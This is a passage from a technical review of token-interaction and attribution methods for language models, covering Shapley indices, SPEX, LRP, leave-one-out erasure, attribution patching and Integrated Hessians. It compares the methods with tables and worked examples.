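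The findings on syntax are less stable. Singhvi and colleagues correlated interaction strength with syntactic distance, the number of grammatical links connecting two words, so a negative correlation means that grammatically close words interact more. In the 2024 version, all the significant correlations were negative, and stronger in BERT. An earlier abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution* (2023), also found more reliance on syntax in masked models such as BERT. The 2025 version reports the reverse. Its correlations are consistently negative in GPT-2, between −0.05 and −0.09, but range from −0.09 to 0.04 in BERT.

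The 2025 version calls GPT-2's correlation strong, but a correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank. The texts were also 20 tokens long instead of 50, which alone could have affected the comparison. The evidence for idioms as a source of interaction is therefore stronger than the evidence for syntax, at least in these two small models.

Researchers can also test interaction measures on a model whose rules are known. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks on artificial languages until they made no errors. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical, so a good measure should rank that pair above all others. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking gets about 0.5.

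| Measure | Zero vectors | Samples from valid strings | Samples from invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Joint effect of the pair | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The last row is f(x) − f(x without i and j), which Jumelet and Zuidema call Group Ablation. It doesn't subtract each token's individual effect, so a pair can score highly because one of its tokens matters a lot, even if the two don't interact. The choice of removal operator made as much difference as the choice of formula. Replacing tokens with zero vectors gave the worst results for both Shapley indices, and Archipelago went from below chance to perfect when the replacements came from invalid strings.

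The removal operators ranked differently on a real language model. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the measures to RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, and checked how highly each word's interaction with its grammatical parent ranked. For the Shapley interaction index, zero vectors now did best, at 0.75, against 0.67 for padding tokens. For the joint effect, padding tokens did better than zero vectors (0.76 against 0.70), and replacing erased tokens with randomly sampled words lowered the ranking to about chance. Nobody knows how much RoBERTa relies on the link between a word and its parent, so these figures measure agreement with grammar, not faithfulness. Still, a removal operator that recovers the rules of a small artificial language may be a poor choice for a large model.

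### Searching for a few large interactions

Scoring every pair in a text of n tokens takes n(n − 1)/2 joint erasures. That is 190 for 20 tokens and 499,500 for 1,000 tokens, while computing all the leave-one-out scores for the longer text takes 1,001 runs. These counts cover only one context, with every other token left in place. According to Kang and colleagues, general methods for computing Shapley-type interactions stop being practical at about 20 inputs.

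Kang and colleagues get around this with SPEX, which relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions are large. In their example, "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" changes the classifier's answer from positive to negative. Both "never" and "fails" get positive scores when tokens are scored individually, whereas SPEX assigns the effect to the combination of the two words.

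The method represents the model's outputs on all masked versions of a text as a sum of coefficients F(T), one for each set of tokens T:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(number of tokens in both S and T) · F(T),

where S is the set of tokens left in place. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off. For a pair, F is one quarter of the average of Δ over all contexts, with every context weighted equally. In "not bad" there is only the empty context, so the coefficient is 3.5/4 = 0.875.

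SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing every set:

1. It masks tokens in patterns that sort the coefficients into a few hundred groups, so that the experimenter can calculate the sum of each group from the outputs. With few large coefficients, many groups contain just one.
2. It repeats the runs with a fixed set of positions switched between masked and unmasked. A coefficient changes sign if its set includes an odd number of those positions.
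3. Different switches produce a sequence of sign changes that identifies the tokens. An error-correcting code, of the kind used for noisy radio signals, recovers the sequence even when some of the signs are wrong.
4. It subtracts the coefficients already found and tries again on groups that held more than one.

With the published settings, SPEX takes roughly 38,000 model runs for 1,000 tokens, according to Kang and colleagues' formula. That is less than a tenth of the joint erasures needed to score every pair, and SPEX also finds interactions among three or more tokens. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

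Tens of thousands of runs are still too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold by using a second regularity, which is that large interactions are usually hierarchical. If three tokens interact strongly, their pairs tend to have large coefficients too. On film reviews and captioned images, dropping one member from a large interaction left a set that was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

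Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier representation and not from the model. In a pure conjunction of three words, no word or pair has any effect without the rest. The coefficients for the single words and the pairs are still as large in absolute value as the one for the triple, because they average over contexts in which the other words are sometimes present. A large coefficient for a pair therefore doesn't mean that the two words would interact without the third.

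ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, runs the language model on each version, and trains gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) to predict the output from the mask. It then calculates the coefficients directly from the trees, without running the language model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. For a review of 300 words, Butler and colleagues' settings require between 4,900 and 19,700 runs, compared with 44,850 for erasing every pair of words jointly.

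Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a linear model that gives each word a separate score. On new random masks, ProxySPEX predicted the language model's output 15% to 25% more accurately, and removing the words it selected changed the output over 20% more. They also applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, erasing heads by setting their outputs to zero while the model answered history questions. Interactions between heads, particularly within the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in later layers. The model stayed more accurate when they considered these interactions in choosing which heads to remove than when they used separate scores, as one would expect if some heads compensate for the loss of others.

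Both methods depend on their assumptions about the structure of interactions. SPEX can fail if many interactions are large. The trees in ProxySPEX do worse when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations. The detector of unmatched quotation marks is a simple example, with a large coefficient for the pair and none for either mark alone. A tree splits on one input at a time, so neither mark looks useful until the tree has split on the other.

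The coefficients also measure something different from the pairwise ablation score. A random mask removes about half of the tokens, so SPEX and ProxySPEX mostly measure how two words interact in badly damaged texts. Their accuracy tests use similarly damaged texts. In the spam filter, the coefficient of every pair is exactly zero, although each pair has a score of −1 in the intact message.

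## Single-token erasure as the reference for faster attribution methods

Even leave-one-out scores require a separate model run for each token, so researchers often use faster token scores, such as attention weights and gradients. They check these faster scores by erasing tokens one at a time from a limited number of texts and measuring how well the faster scores agree with the erasure scores. Many papers call the erasure scores "ground truth", a phrase that can mean three different things.

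### The target, the intervention and the process

Ground truth can be the number that a method was built to approximate. Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT to reproduce a large language model's leave-one-out scores with a fraction of the computation, so any difference from the exact scores is an error in AttriBoT.

Ground truth can mean the true effect of one specific intervention. For example, blocking attention to the word "superb" changes a classifier's logit by a definite amount, which is the leave-one-out score. Researchers can compare any attribution with this score, but a mismatch isn't an error if the attribution was meant to measure something else.

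In its most ambitious sense, "ground truth" means the process by which the model reached its output, which is what faithfulness is about. By definition, a leave-one-out score is AttriBoT's target and measures the effect of an erasure. It describes the model's process only if the model handles the remaining words much as it did in the intact text, no other word can take over the missing word's role, and the change in output doesn't come from the damaged text being unusual.

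In the earlier review, the redundant words "superb" and "wonderful" each had a leave-one-out score of only 0.1. A fast method that gives both words high scores disagrees with this reference because it overestimates the effect of erasing either word alone, but it may still correctly identify which words the classifier used.

### From attention weights to relevance propagation

Attention weights are available from every run without extra computation, but Jain and Wallace (2019) questioned whether they show where a model gets its information. They found that attention weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that one can often change the weights without changing the output much. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) also cites Serrano and Smith, who found that gradients predict the effect of zeroing an attention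 weight better than the weight itself does.

The vector at the position of "film" soon contains information about neighbouring words, so attention to that position isn't just attention to "film". Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, accounts for this by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. If the final position attends to the position of "film" with weight 0.5, and that position attended to "superb" with weight 0.4 in the layer before, this route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the score of "superb". The full score is the sum over all such routes.

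*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes rollout as an early attempt to approximate leave-one-out scores. The paper calls the method incomplete because it leaves out the small networks that follow each attention step and the value vectors, which hold the information that attention carries between positions.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes these parts into account. It passes the output score backwards, layer by layer. Where a unit adds up weighted inputs, LRP divides the unit's share of the score among them in proportion to what each contributed to the sum. The token scores therefore add up to the output score.

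Attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and there is no obvious way to divide credit between the factors of a product. You et al. compare two solutions. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the credit to the value vectors. AttnLRP gives half to each, then passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax that produced them.

With equal splitting, a factor's share oddly depends on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If a program computes (2 × 3) × 4, LRP gives 12 of the 24 to the factor 4 and 12 to the product 2 × 3, which it then splits into 6 and 6. If the program computes 2 × (3 × 4), the factor 2 gets 12 instead. The table also includes Integrated Gradients, whose path starts at a baseline of zero.

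| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP on 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, erasing with zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Leave-one-out scores can't depend on the order of multiplication because they are computed only from the outputs. The totals also show that LRP was built for a different purpose. Its scores have to add up to 24, so no version of LRP could match the leave-one-out scores exactly. Correlation doesn't penalise this difference in totals because it ignores scale.

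You et al. then looked for the same problem in trained networks. They built two small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with the same weights and outputs, but multiplied the matrices in a different order in each. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients each gave the same scores for both networks, while the AttnLRP scores for the two correlated at only 0.79. Integrated Gradients correlated with the leave-one-out scores at −0.37, and AttnLRP at about zero, so a method can be independent of the implementation and still disagree with erasure. The same direct test can't be run on ordinary transformers because they use a softmax function in their attention step, which these networks did not.

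### Agreement with leave-one-out scores in BERT

In their main experiment, You and colleagues used two BERT classifiers, one fine-tuned on short film reviews (SST) and the other on long ones (IMDB). They hid one token at a time with the attention mask and recorded how much the predicted label's logit fell. For each review, they computed the Pearson correlation between these falls and a faster method's scores, then averaged the correlations over all reviews.

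They also ran two deletion tests, one starting with the most relevant tokens and the other with the least relevant. The deletion score measures the gap between the two curves, so a good ranking gets a high score.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Deletion score, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
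| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

None of the faster methods is a good substitute for leave-one-out scores. Even a correlation of 0.52 corresponds to only about 27% of the variance. The near-zero correlations for Integrated Gradients need some caution, because You and colleagues don't state which baseline they used. They also scale each set of scores to add up to one. If the original total is negative, this scaling reverses every sign, and positive and negative correlations may then cancel in the average.

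You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST largely to the softmax function. AttnLRP replaces softmax with a straight-line approximation that is accurate only for small changes, and erasing a token can be a large change. But CP-LRP avoids both softmax and the equal split, so comparing the two methods doesn't separate their effects.

They also switched from the AttnLRP rule to the CP-LRP rule in only some layers, and concluded that the switch helps most in the middle and later layers. On SST, switching the last six of the twelve layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well, because switching the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but switching the last two lowered it to 0.20.

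### Why two erasure tests disagree

The leave-one-out scores correlate perfectly with themselves, yet both LRP variants do better on the deletion test. The difference is small on SST, but on IMDB the leave-one-out scores get less than half the deletion score of either variant. Also on SST, CP-LRP correlates better with the leave-one-out scores, while AttnLRP does better on the deletion test. Both tests erase tokens from the same classifier's input, so erasure by itself doesn't determine which attribution is best.

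Redundancy can cause such a disagreement. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful" from the earlier example, plus "pleasant", which adds 0.5 to the logit whatever else is present. "Pleasant" ranks first by leave-one-out score, with 0.5 against 0.1 for each of the other two words, but last by Shapley value, with 0.5 against 1.05 for each.

| Order of erasure | Full text | One word erased | Two words erased | All three erased |
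|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: "pleasant", "superb", "wonderful" | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Shapley: "superb", "wonderful", "pleasant" | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The exact leave-one-out ranking does better after one erasure and much worse after two. Its advantage at the first erasure holds for any model, because no single erasure lowers the output more than erasing the token with the highest leave-one-out score, provided that the test uses the same removal operator. The guarantee doesn't extend to later erasures, because each score measures the effect of removing one token while all the others are still in place.

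On IMDB, the leave-one-out scores lacked even that initial advantage. To save computation, You and colleagues ran the deletion test on blocks of 16 tokens but still computed leave-one-out scores for single tokens. The effect of erasing a block can differ greatly from the sum of its tokens' scores. IMDB reviews are also about ten times as long as SST reviews, so they can contain more redundant praise.

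This explanation fits the SST results less well. In the invented review, the leave-one-out ranking would do worse in both directions of the deletion test. On SST, it was the best of the five at picking tokens that could be erased first without harm, and it fell behind the LRP variants only when the top-ranked tokens were erased first. Chance may explain part of this, since there was only one classifier and the differences were a few hundredths. The damaged texts may also contribute, since a deletion test soon erases far more than one word.

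The choice of reference should therefore depend on the question. Leave-one-out scores are the right reference for predicting how one small edit to a text will change the model's output. A test that erases several words together is more relevant for finding words that jointly support a prediction.

### Methods built to predict erasure

AttriBoT is much closer to its reference than the methods that You and colleagues tested, because Liu and colleagues designed every part of it to approximate leave-one-out scores. It scores sentences or paragraphs instead of single tokens. Besides reusing stored computations, it saves time in two ways:

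- It first erases whole paragraphs, keeps only those with the largest effects, and then scores the sentences in them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia paragraphs, the effect of erasing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- It has a smaller model from the same family score the large model's response. With Llama 3.1 70B as the large model, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the exact ones, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model at 0.88.

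Together, these shortcuts can make AttriBoT more than 300 times faster than exact erasure. Since only a few sources usually matter to an answer, Liu and colleagues judge each approximation by how highly it ranks the sources with unusually large exact scores. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sources included 85% of those high-scoring sources.

These results are strong as approximations to a target, but they are weaker evidence about how the 70-billion-parameter model produces its response. A model with about one seventieth of the parameters produces similar scores, so the scores probably depend mostly on how the response relates to the sources, which any competent model in the family can detect. If the large model reached its answer in an unusual way, the small model's scores probably wouldn't show it.

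Liu and colleagues also compared AttriBoT with ContextCite, a 2024 method that erases random sets of sources and fits a linear model to the results. AttriBoT matched the leave-one-out scores equally well with far less computation. But only AttriBoT is designed to approximate those scores. If a random half of the sources is erased each time, ContextCite's linear model gives each source roughly its average effect across many partly erased texts. Applied to words, this method gives "superb" a score of 1.05, the average of its effect with "wonderful" present (0.1) and with "wonderful" missing (2). The leave-one-out score is 0.1 because it measures a different quantity, so the gap between the two scores is not an estimation error.

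Cohen-Wang and colleagues use random erasures in a different way, to find out which attention heads are informative. Their method, AT2, computes the score of a source s as

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · a_h(s),

where a_h(s) is the attention that head h pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ_h is a learned weight for that head. To learn the weights, they take 2,000 examples, hide each token of the context with probability ½, and repeat this 32 times per example. They then choose the weights that make the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate best with the log-odds of the original response. This takes the equivalent of about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring a new response from Llama-3.1-8B then takes less than half the time of a single run.

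They tested AT2 on two models that answered questions from documents or summarised news, and on a reasoning model whose final answers they traced back to its intermediate reasoning. In one test, they erased the five top-ranked sources together. In the other, they erased random sets of sources and checked whether the summed scores predicted the probability of the response. AT2 consistently beat gradients and plain averages of the attention weights, and performed about as well as linear models fitted separately to each response using many erasures.

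These results show that some attention heads contain enough information to predict the effects of erasure well, even though a plain average over heads can predict them poorly, as it did for Phi-3.5-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use erasure as ground truth both to train AT2 and to evaluate it, so AT2 has the advantage that Pham and colleagues described for methods that resemble the test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues limit their claim to the effects of removing sources.

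They also tried a more practical test, removing the passages that AT2 ranked low and asking the model again. On HotpotQA, this improved the answers more than removing the passages ranked low by a separate linear model fitted to 32 erasures. This shows that the scores are useful, but a passage can help with the second answer even if the model didn't use it for the first.

### Erasing internal edits in reasoning models

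Integrated Gradients had almost no correlation with erasure in BERT. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) reports a much better result with two recent models that write out their reasoning, but it erased something other than input tokens.

Im and colleagues' models judged whether the author of a story was in the wrong, and some prompts suggested that the author was. The researchers trained a small network to imitate the effect of adding or removing this suggestion. The network edits the model's internal vector at each token, halfway through the layers, so that the model's predictions for a fixed response become more like its predictions under the other prompt. They then set the edit at one token to zero, reran the remaining layers and measured how much of the imitation was lost. They did this for ten edits per response, five with the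 largest Integrated Gradients scores and five chosen at random. The table gives the median rank correlation between these losses and each of three scores.

| Score | Gemma-4-E4B-it | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP, a method similar to LRP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The order is the reverse of the one in BERT, where the LRP variants did best and Integrated Gradients worst. This is likely because Im et al. start the path for Integrated Gradients from zero edits, the same value that their erasure restores, so both measurements compare the edit with the same alternative. You et al. erased tokens by blocking attention, which no baseline vector for Integrated Gradients matches exactly. RelP also uses different rules from CP-LRP and AttnLRP, so its low figures don't contradict theirs.

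The choice of edits raised the correlations. When Im and colleagues instead included every token in a few responses, agreement dropped, probably because most edits have small effects that are hard to distinguish from noise.

Agreement with the erased edits is also weak evidence about the original model unless the edits resemble its own computation. Im and colleagues therefore tested their conclusions on the model without the edits. The highest scores were often on the wording of the question and on tokens such as line breaks and indentation. Replacing the model's own vectors at those tokens with vectors from the other prompt reproduced 16% of the prompt's effect in Gemma and 19% in DeepSeek, several times more than doing the same at an equal number of random tokens. This is evidence that information about the suggestion passes through those tokens, although most of its effect remains unexplained.

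### Checking gradients against activation patching

Activation patching provides the equivalent of a leave-one-out score for internal components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country. An experimenter can replace one neuron's value with its value on the same prompt about Beijing, then measure how much less probable "Spain" becomes. For a 1,024-token prompt, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion such values to test.

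Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate for a component is

(value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) · gradient of the output.

Kramár and colleagues found two reasons why attribution patching can miss an important component. The first is that the gradient describes only small changes. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's, so its attention weight is 0.998. If patching changes the difference to −1, the weight falls to 0.27. But near the starting point, the weight barely changes with the scores, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.017. Recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model corrects this.

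The other reason is cancellation. A component may raise the output directly by 10 and lower it by 9 through its effect on later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1. To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

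The researchers use the attribution patching estimates to decide which components to patch first, then measure those effects exactly. This catches false alarms but can overlook components whose effects were underestimated, so they also patch random sets of the remaining components to put a statistical upper limit on any effect they missed. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the largest effects with less computation than the alternatives they tried. Anyone using fast token scores could check them in the same way, by erasing the top-ranked tokens in the text they want to explain instead of relying on a correlation from other texts.

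Even exact patching measures only the effect of an intervention. Kramár and colleagues use this effect as their ground truth, but acknowledge that it often differs from a component's direct effect on the output, because later components can compensate for the change. In the worst case, they say, exact patching may make an important component look unimportant. Direct effects are also an incomplete reference, since they miss components that influence the output only through others.

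### A reference that does not depend on erasure

Another way to get a reference is to build a model whose reasons are partly known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, add artificial tokens to ordinary training texts and let those tokens determine the label. A good attribution method should then rank them first. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- a single token that gives the label;
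- a token that gives the label only if a second token is also present;
- a pair of tokens whose order gives the label.

They added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20% larger and trained BERT and LSTM classifiers on the mixture. They also inserted some of the special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifiers wouldn't treat every text containing one as a special case.

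A classifier that has learned the shortcut should do well on texts where only the shortcut predicts the label. Classifiers trained with the shortcuts had at least 99.7% accuracy on such texts, while those trained without them had 50%. This check doesn't erase anything, so it avoids the assumptions that leave-one-out scores rely on.

The next table gives results for BERT on SST, IMDB and a set of comments labeled for toxicity. Each figure is the share of shortcut tokens that a method ranked at the top, and the ranges cover the three datasets. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector at a token.

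| Method | One token | Token with a second token | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

Integrated Gradients did badly here too, which supports the doubts about using it with BERT. Its results also depended heavily on the baseline. The gradient norm did best, although Liu and colleagues and Cohen-Wang and colleagues both found that gradient norms predicted the effects of erasure less well than other methods. Their models and tasks were different, and a method that finds the decisive tokens may still be poor at predicting how much the output changes without them. The gradient norm's success was also specific to BERT, since in the LSTMs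 it found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts.

Planted shortcuts show which tokens matter but not how much, so they can't validate the sizes of attribution scores. They are also simple rules learned by specially trained classifiers, and a method that finds an artificial token may miss subtler clues in ordinary text.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out scores, but such scores could fail on some of their film reviews. They chose the shortcut's label at random, so about half of the reviews already had the label that the shortcut gives. Erasing the shortcut from one of these leaves a review whose own words support the same label. The output might then hardly change, and the shortcut would get a low score even though the classifier had learned to follow it. That score wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because the classifier may use both kinds of evidence when they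 agree. Bastings and colleagues also made test sets in which the shortcut always contradicts the review's original label. Testing leave-one-out scores on both versions would show how much this redundancy affects them.

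## Approximate interaction scores and the quantities they estimate

Erasing every pair of tokens in a long text takes too many runs of the model, and averaging over contexts takes even more. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours on 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each, even for a five-layer network.

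Approximate interaction scores replace most of these runs with derivatives or attention weights. Some approximate the pairwise ablation score, but others measure a different quantity and would differ from that score even if computed exactly.

### The second derivative at the intact text

The counterpart of the gradient for two inputs is the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how fast the slope for input i changes as input j changes. It is zero everywhere if the effects of the two inputs are additive. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives.

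To get a score for a pair, one multiplies the mixed derivative at the intact text by each input's distance from its replacement value b:

(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

If the replacement is zero, the approximate interaction score for two single-number inputs is their Hessian entry times both inputs. Each token is a vector, so the score for two tokens is the sum of these products over every pair of numbers, one from each vector.

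With 4,096 numbers per token, the full Hessian for a text of 1,000 tokens has about 17 trillion entries. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models*, abandoned second derivatives for larger models because of the memory they require. But pair scores can be computed without storing the full Hessian. A Hessian-vector product multiplies the Hessian by a chosen vector without constructing it, and takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient. If the vector contains the difference between one token and its replacement, and zeros everywhere else, one product is enough to score that token with all the others, so 1,000 products cover all 499,500 pairs.

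*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) also uses Hessian-vector products, but to score single tokens. It combines second derivatives with attention and with the change in the output when a token is masked. For each token, it keeps only the second derivatives with respect to the numbers in that token's own vector, so this part of the score can't detect an interaction between two tokens. For example, if two tokens are represented by single numbers x and y, and the output is x · y, every second derivative it keeps is zero.

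Pramanik and colleagues argue that second derivatives stay informative where gradients vanish, which is true at the bottom of a valley, such as x² at 0, but not on a plateau. Their example of a vanishing gradient is a plateau. They use log(1 + e^z) with z far below zero, and at z = −10 its first and second derivatives are both about 0.00005.

### How the second derivative relates to erasure

An exact formula links the mixed derivative to the pairwise ablation score. Let bᵢ and bⱼ be the vectors that replace tokens i and j, and keep the rest of the text fixed. Let g(s, t) be the output when token i has the vector bᵢ + s(xᵢ − bᵢ) and token j has the vector bⱼ + t(xⱼ − bⱼ). Token i is intact when s = 1 and erased when s = 0, and t works the same way for token j. The four outputs in the pairwise ablation score are therefore the values of g at the corners of the unit square.

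1. With token j held at t, the effect of token i is g(1, t) − g(0, t). This is the integral of ∂g/∂s as s goes from 0 to 1.
2. The pairwise ablation score is this effect at t = 1 minus the same effect at t = 0.
3. The difference in step 2 is the integral, as t goes from 0 to 1, of the rate at which the effect changes with t.

Putting the steps together gives

pairwise ablation score = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt.

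If each token is a single number, the interaction score from erasing tokens is the integral of the mixed derivative of f over the rectangle between their erased and present values. The Hessian score uses the mixed derivative at one corner, the intact text, as the average over the rectangle. The two scores agree if the mixed derivative is constant over the rectangle, as it is for f = x · y.

The formula holds only when the replacement is a fixed vector, such as zeros, an average or the mask token's vector. It doesn't cover deletion, which also moves the other tokens. The model must also be smooth. A network built only from linear layers and ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, is made of linear pieces joined at bends. Its second derivatives are zero on every piece, and all the interaction comes from the bends, where the second derivatives don't exist.

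An erasure experiment uses only the corners of the square as inputs. Points inside the square contain vectors partway between a word and its replacement, which usually match no word. Derivatives depend on the model's output at these points, so they can differ between functions that have the same erasure scores. For example, x · y and x · y² give the same output for every combination of 0 and 1, so erasing inputs from 1 to 0 can't distinguish them, but their Hessian scores at x = y = 1 are 1 and 2.

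### Integrated Hessians

A token's Integrated Gradients score, which sums gradients along a straight path from a baseline, is itself a function of the text. Janizek and colleagues noticed that Integrated Gradients can therefore explain it too. Applying the method a second time measures how much token j contributes to the score of token i. For two different inputs, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(b + αβ(x − b))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

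where x is now the whole input and b the whole baseline. They named the method Integrated Hessians. Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ are equal, and their sum is the pair's total interaction.

The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that all the Γ values, including each token's score with itself, add up to f(x) − f(b), the change in output from the baseline to the full text. Janizek and colleagues interpret a token's score with itself, Γᵢᵢ, as the token's separate effect, with its interactions subtracted.

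The double integral visits only points where every token has moved the same fraction of the way from its baseline. Writing u for this fraction, αβ, turns it into a single integral:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ (−u log u) · ∂²f(b + u(x − b))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ du.

The weight −u log u is zero at both ends and highest at u = 0.37. With a baseline of zero, the second derivative therefore counts most when every vector in the text has 37% of its normal size, and not at all when the text is intact. The weight integrates to only one quarter, so even if the mixed derivative is constant, Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ add up to only half of the pairwise ablation score.

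To apply the method to networks with ReLU, Janizek and colleagues replace that function after training with a smooth version called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(z) = log(1 + e^(kz)) / k.

(The preprint has a minus sign in the exponent, evidently a misprint.) A larger k gives a sharper bend, closer to ReLU. The paper cites a proof that the replacement changes a network's outputs and first-order attributions very little, and it shows for a one-layer network that a smoother function needs fewer points on the path. BERT and many other transformers already use a smooth function, so they don't need the replacement.

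Janizek and colleagues report that about 50 points are often enough for the scores to add up correctly, and that fewer than 300 were enough in all their problems, although larger models generally need more. For a text of 1,000 tokens, 50 points would take 50,000 Hessian-vector products and 300 points would take 300,000. Each product takes more computation than an ordinary run, so using 300 points would save little or no computation compared with 499,500 joint erasures.

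The path does solve a problem with taking the Hessian at the intact text. Janizek and colleagues built a small network that computes exclusive or, the rule behind the earlier detector of unmatched quotation marks. Its output is flat around every valid input, so its Hessian there is zero. Integrated Gradients gives an input with both marks the same scores as an input with neither. Integrated Hessians finds the negative interaction because its path crosses the region where the output rises and falls.

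They also compared two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, labeled it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a convolutional network labeled it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In another sentence, several negative adjectives describing the same film interacted positively with each other. Janizek and colleagues explain that each further insult matters less once a review is clearly negative, as in the earlier example of two redundant insults.

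### Three functions on which exact methods disagree

The table uses three simple functions to show how much these measures differ even when computed exactly, with every input set to 1 and a baseline of 0. In x · y, both words are needed for a nonzero output, like "kicked" and "bucket". In x · y · z, all three words are needed, and the table scores the pair x and y. In min(x + y, 1), either word alone is enough for the full output, like "superb" and "wonderful".

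| Measure | x · y | x · y · z | min(x + y, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ablation score | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Hessian times inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Integrated Hessians, both orderings | 1/2 | 2/9 | −0.35 |

For x · y, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the Hessian at one corner equals the average over the square. Integrated Hessians gives the pair a total of 1/2 and each word 1/4 on its own, although neither word has any effect without the other.

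For x · y · z, the mixed derivative with respect to x and y is z. The pairwise ablation score and the Hessian both keep z at 1. The two Shapley indices also include the case where z is erased and x and y don't interact, but they weight that case differently. Integrated Hessians reduces z along with x and y. Each measure is correct for the quantity it defines, so a difference between two of them on the same function isn't evidence that either is wrong.

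The third function is flat at x = y = 1 because the sum of 2 is well above the limit of 1. The Hessian there is zero, even though erasing both words removes the whole output and erasing either one alone changes nothing. Smoothing doesn't help much. The function can be written as x + y − ReLU(x + y − 1), and replacing ReLU with SoftPlus at k = 10 gives a Hessian score of about −0.0005 and changes the pairwise ablation score from −1 to −0.86. With k = 1, the scores are −0.20 and −0.24, but they nearly agree only because the smoothing has removed three quarters of the interaction. Smoothing works especially badly for this function because erasing one word puts the input exactly at the bend.

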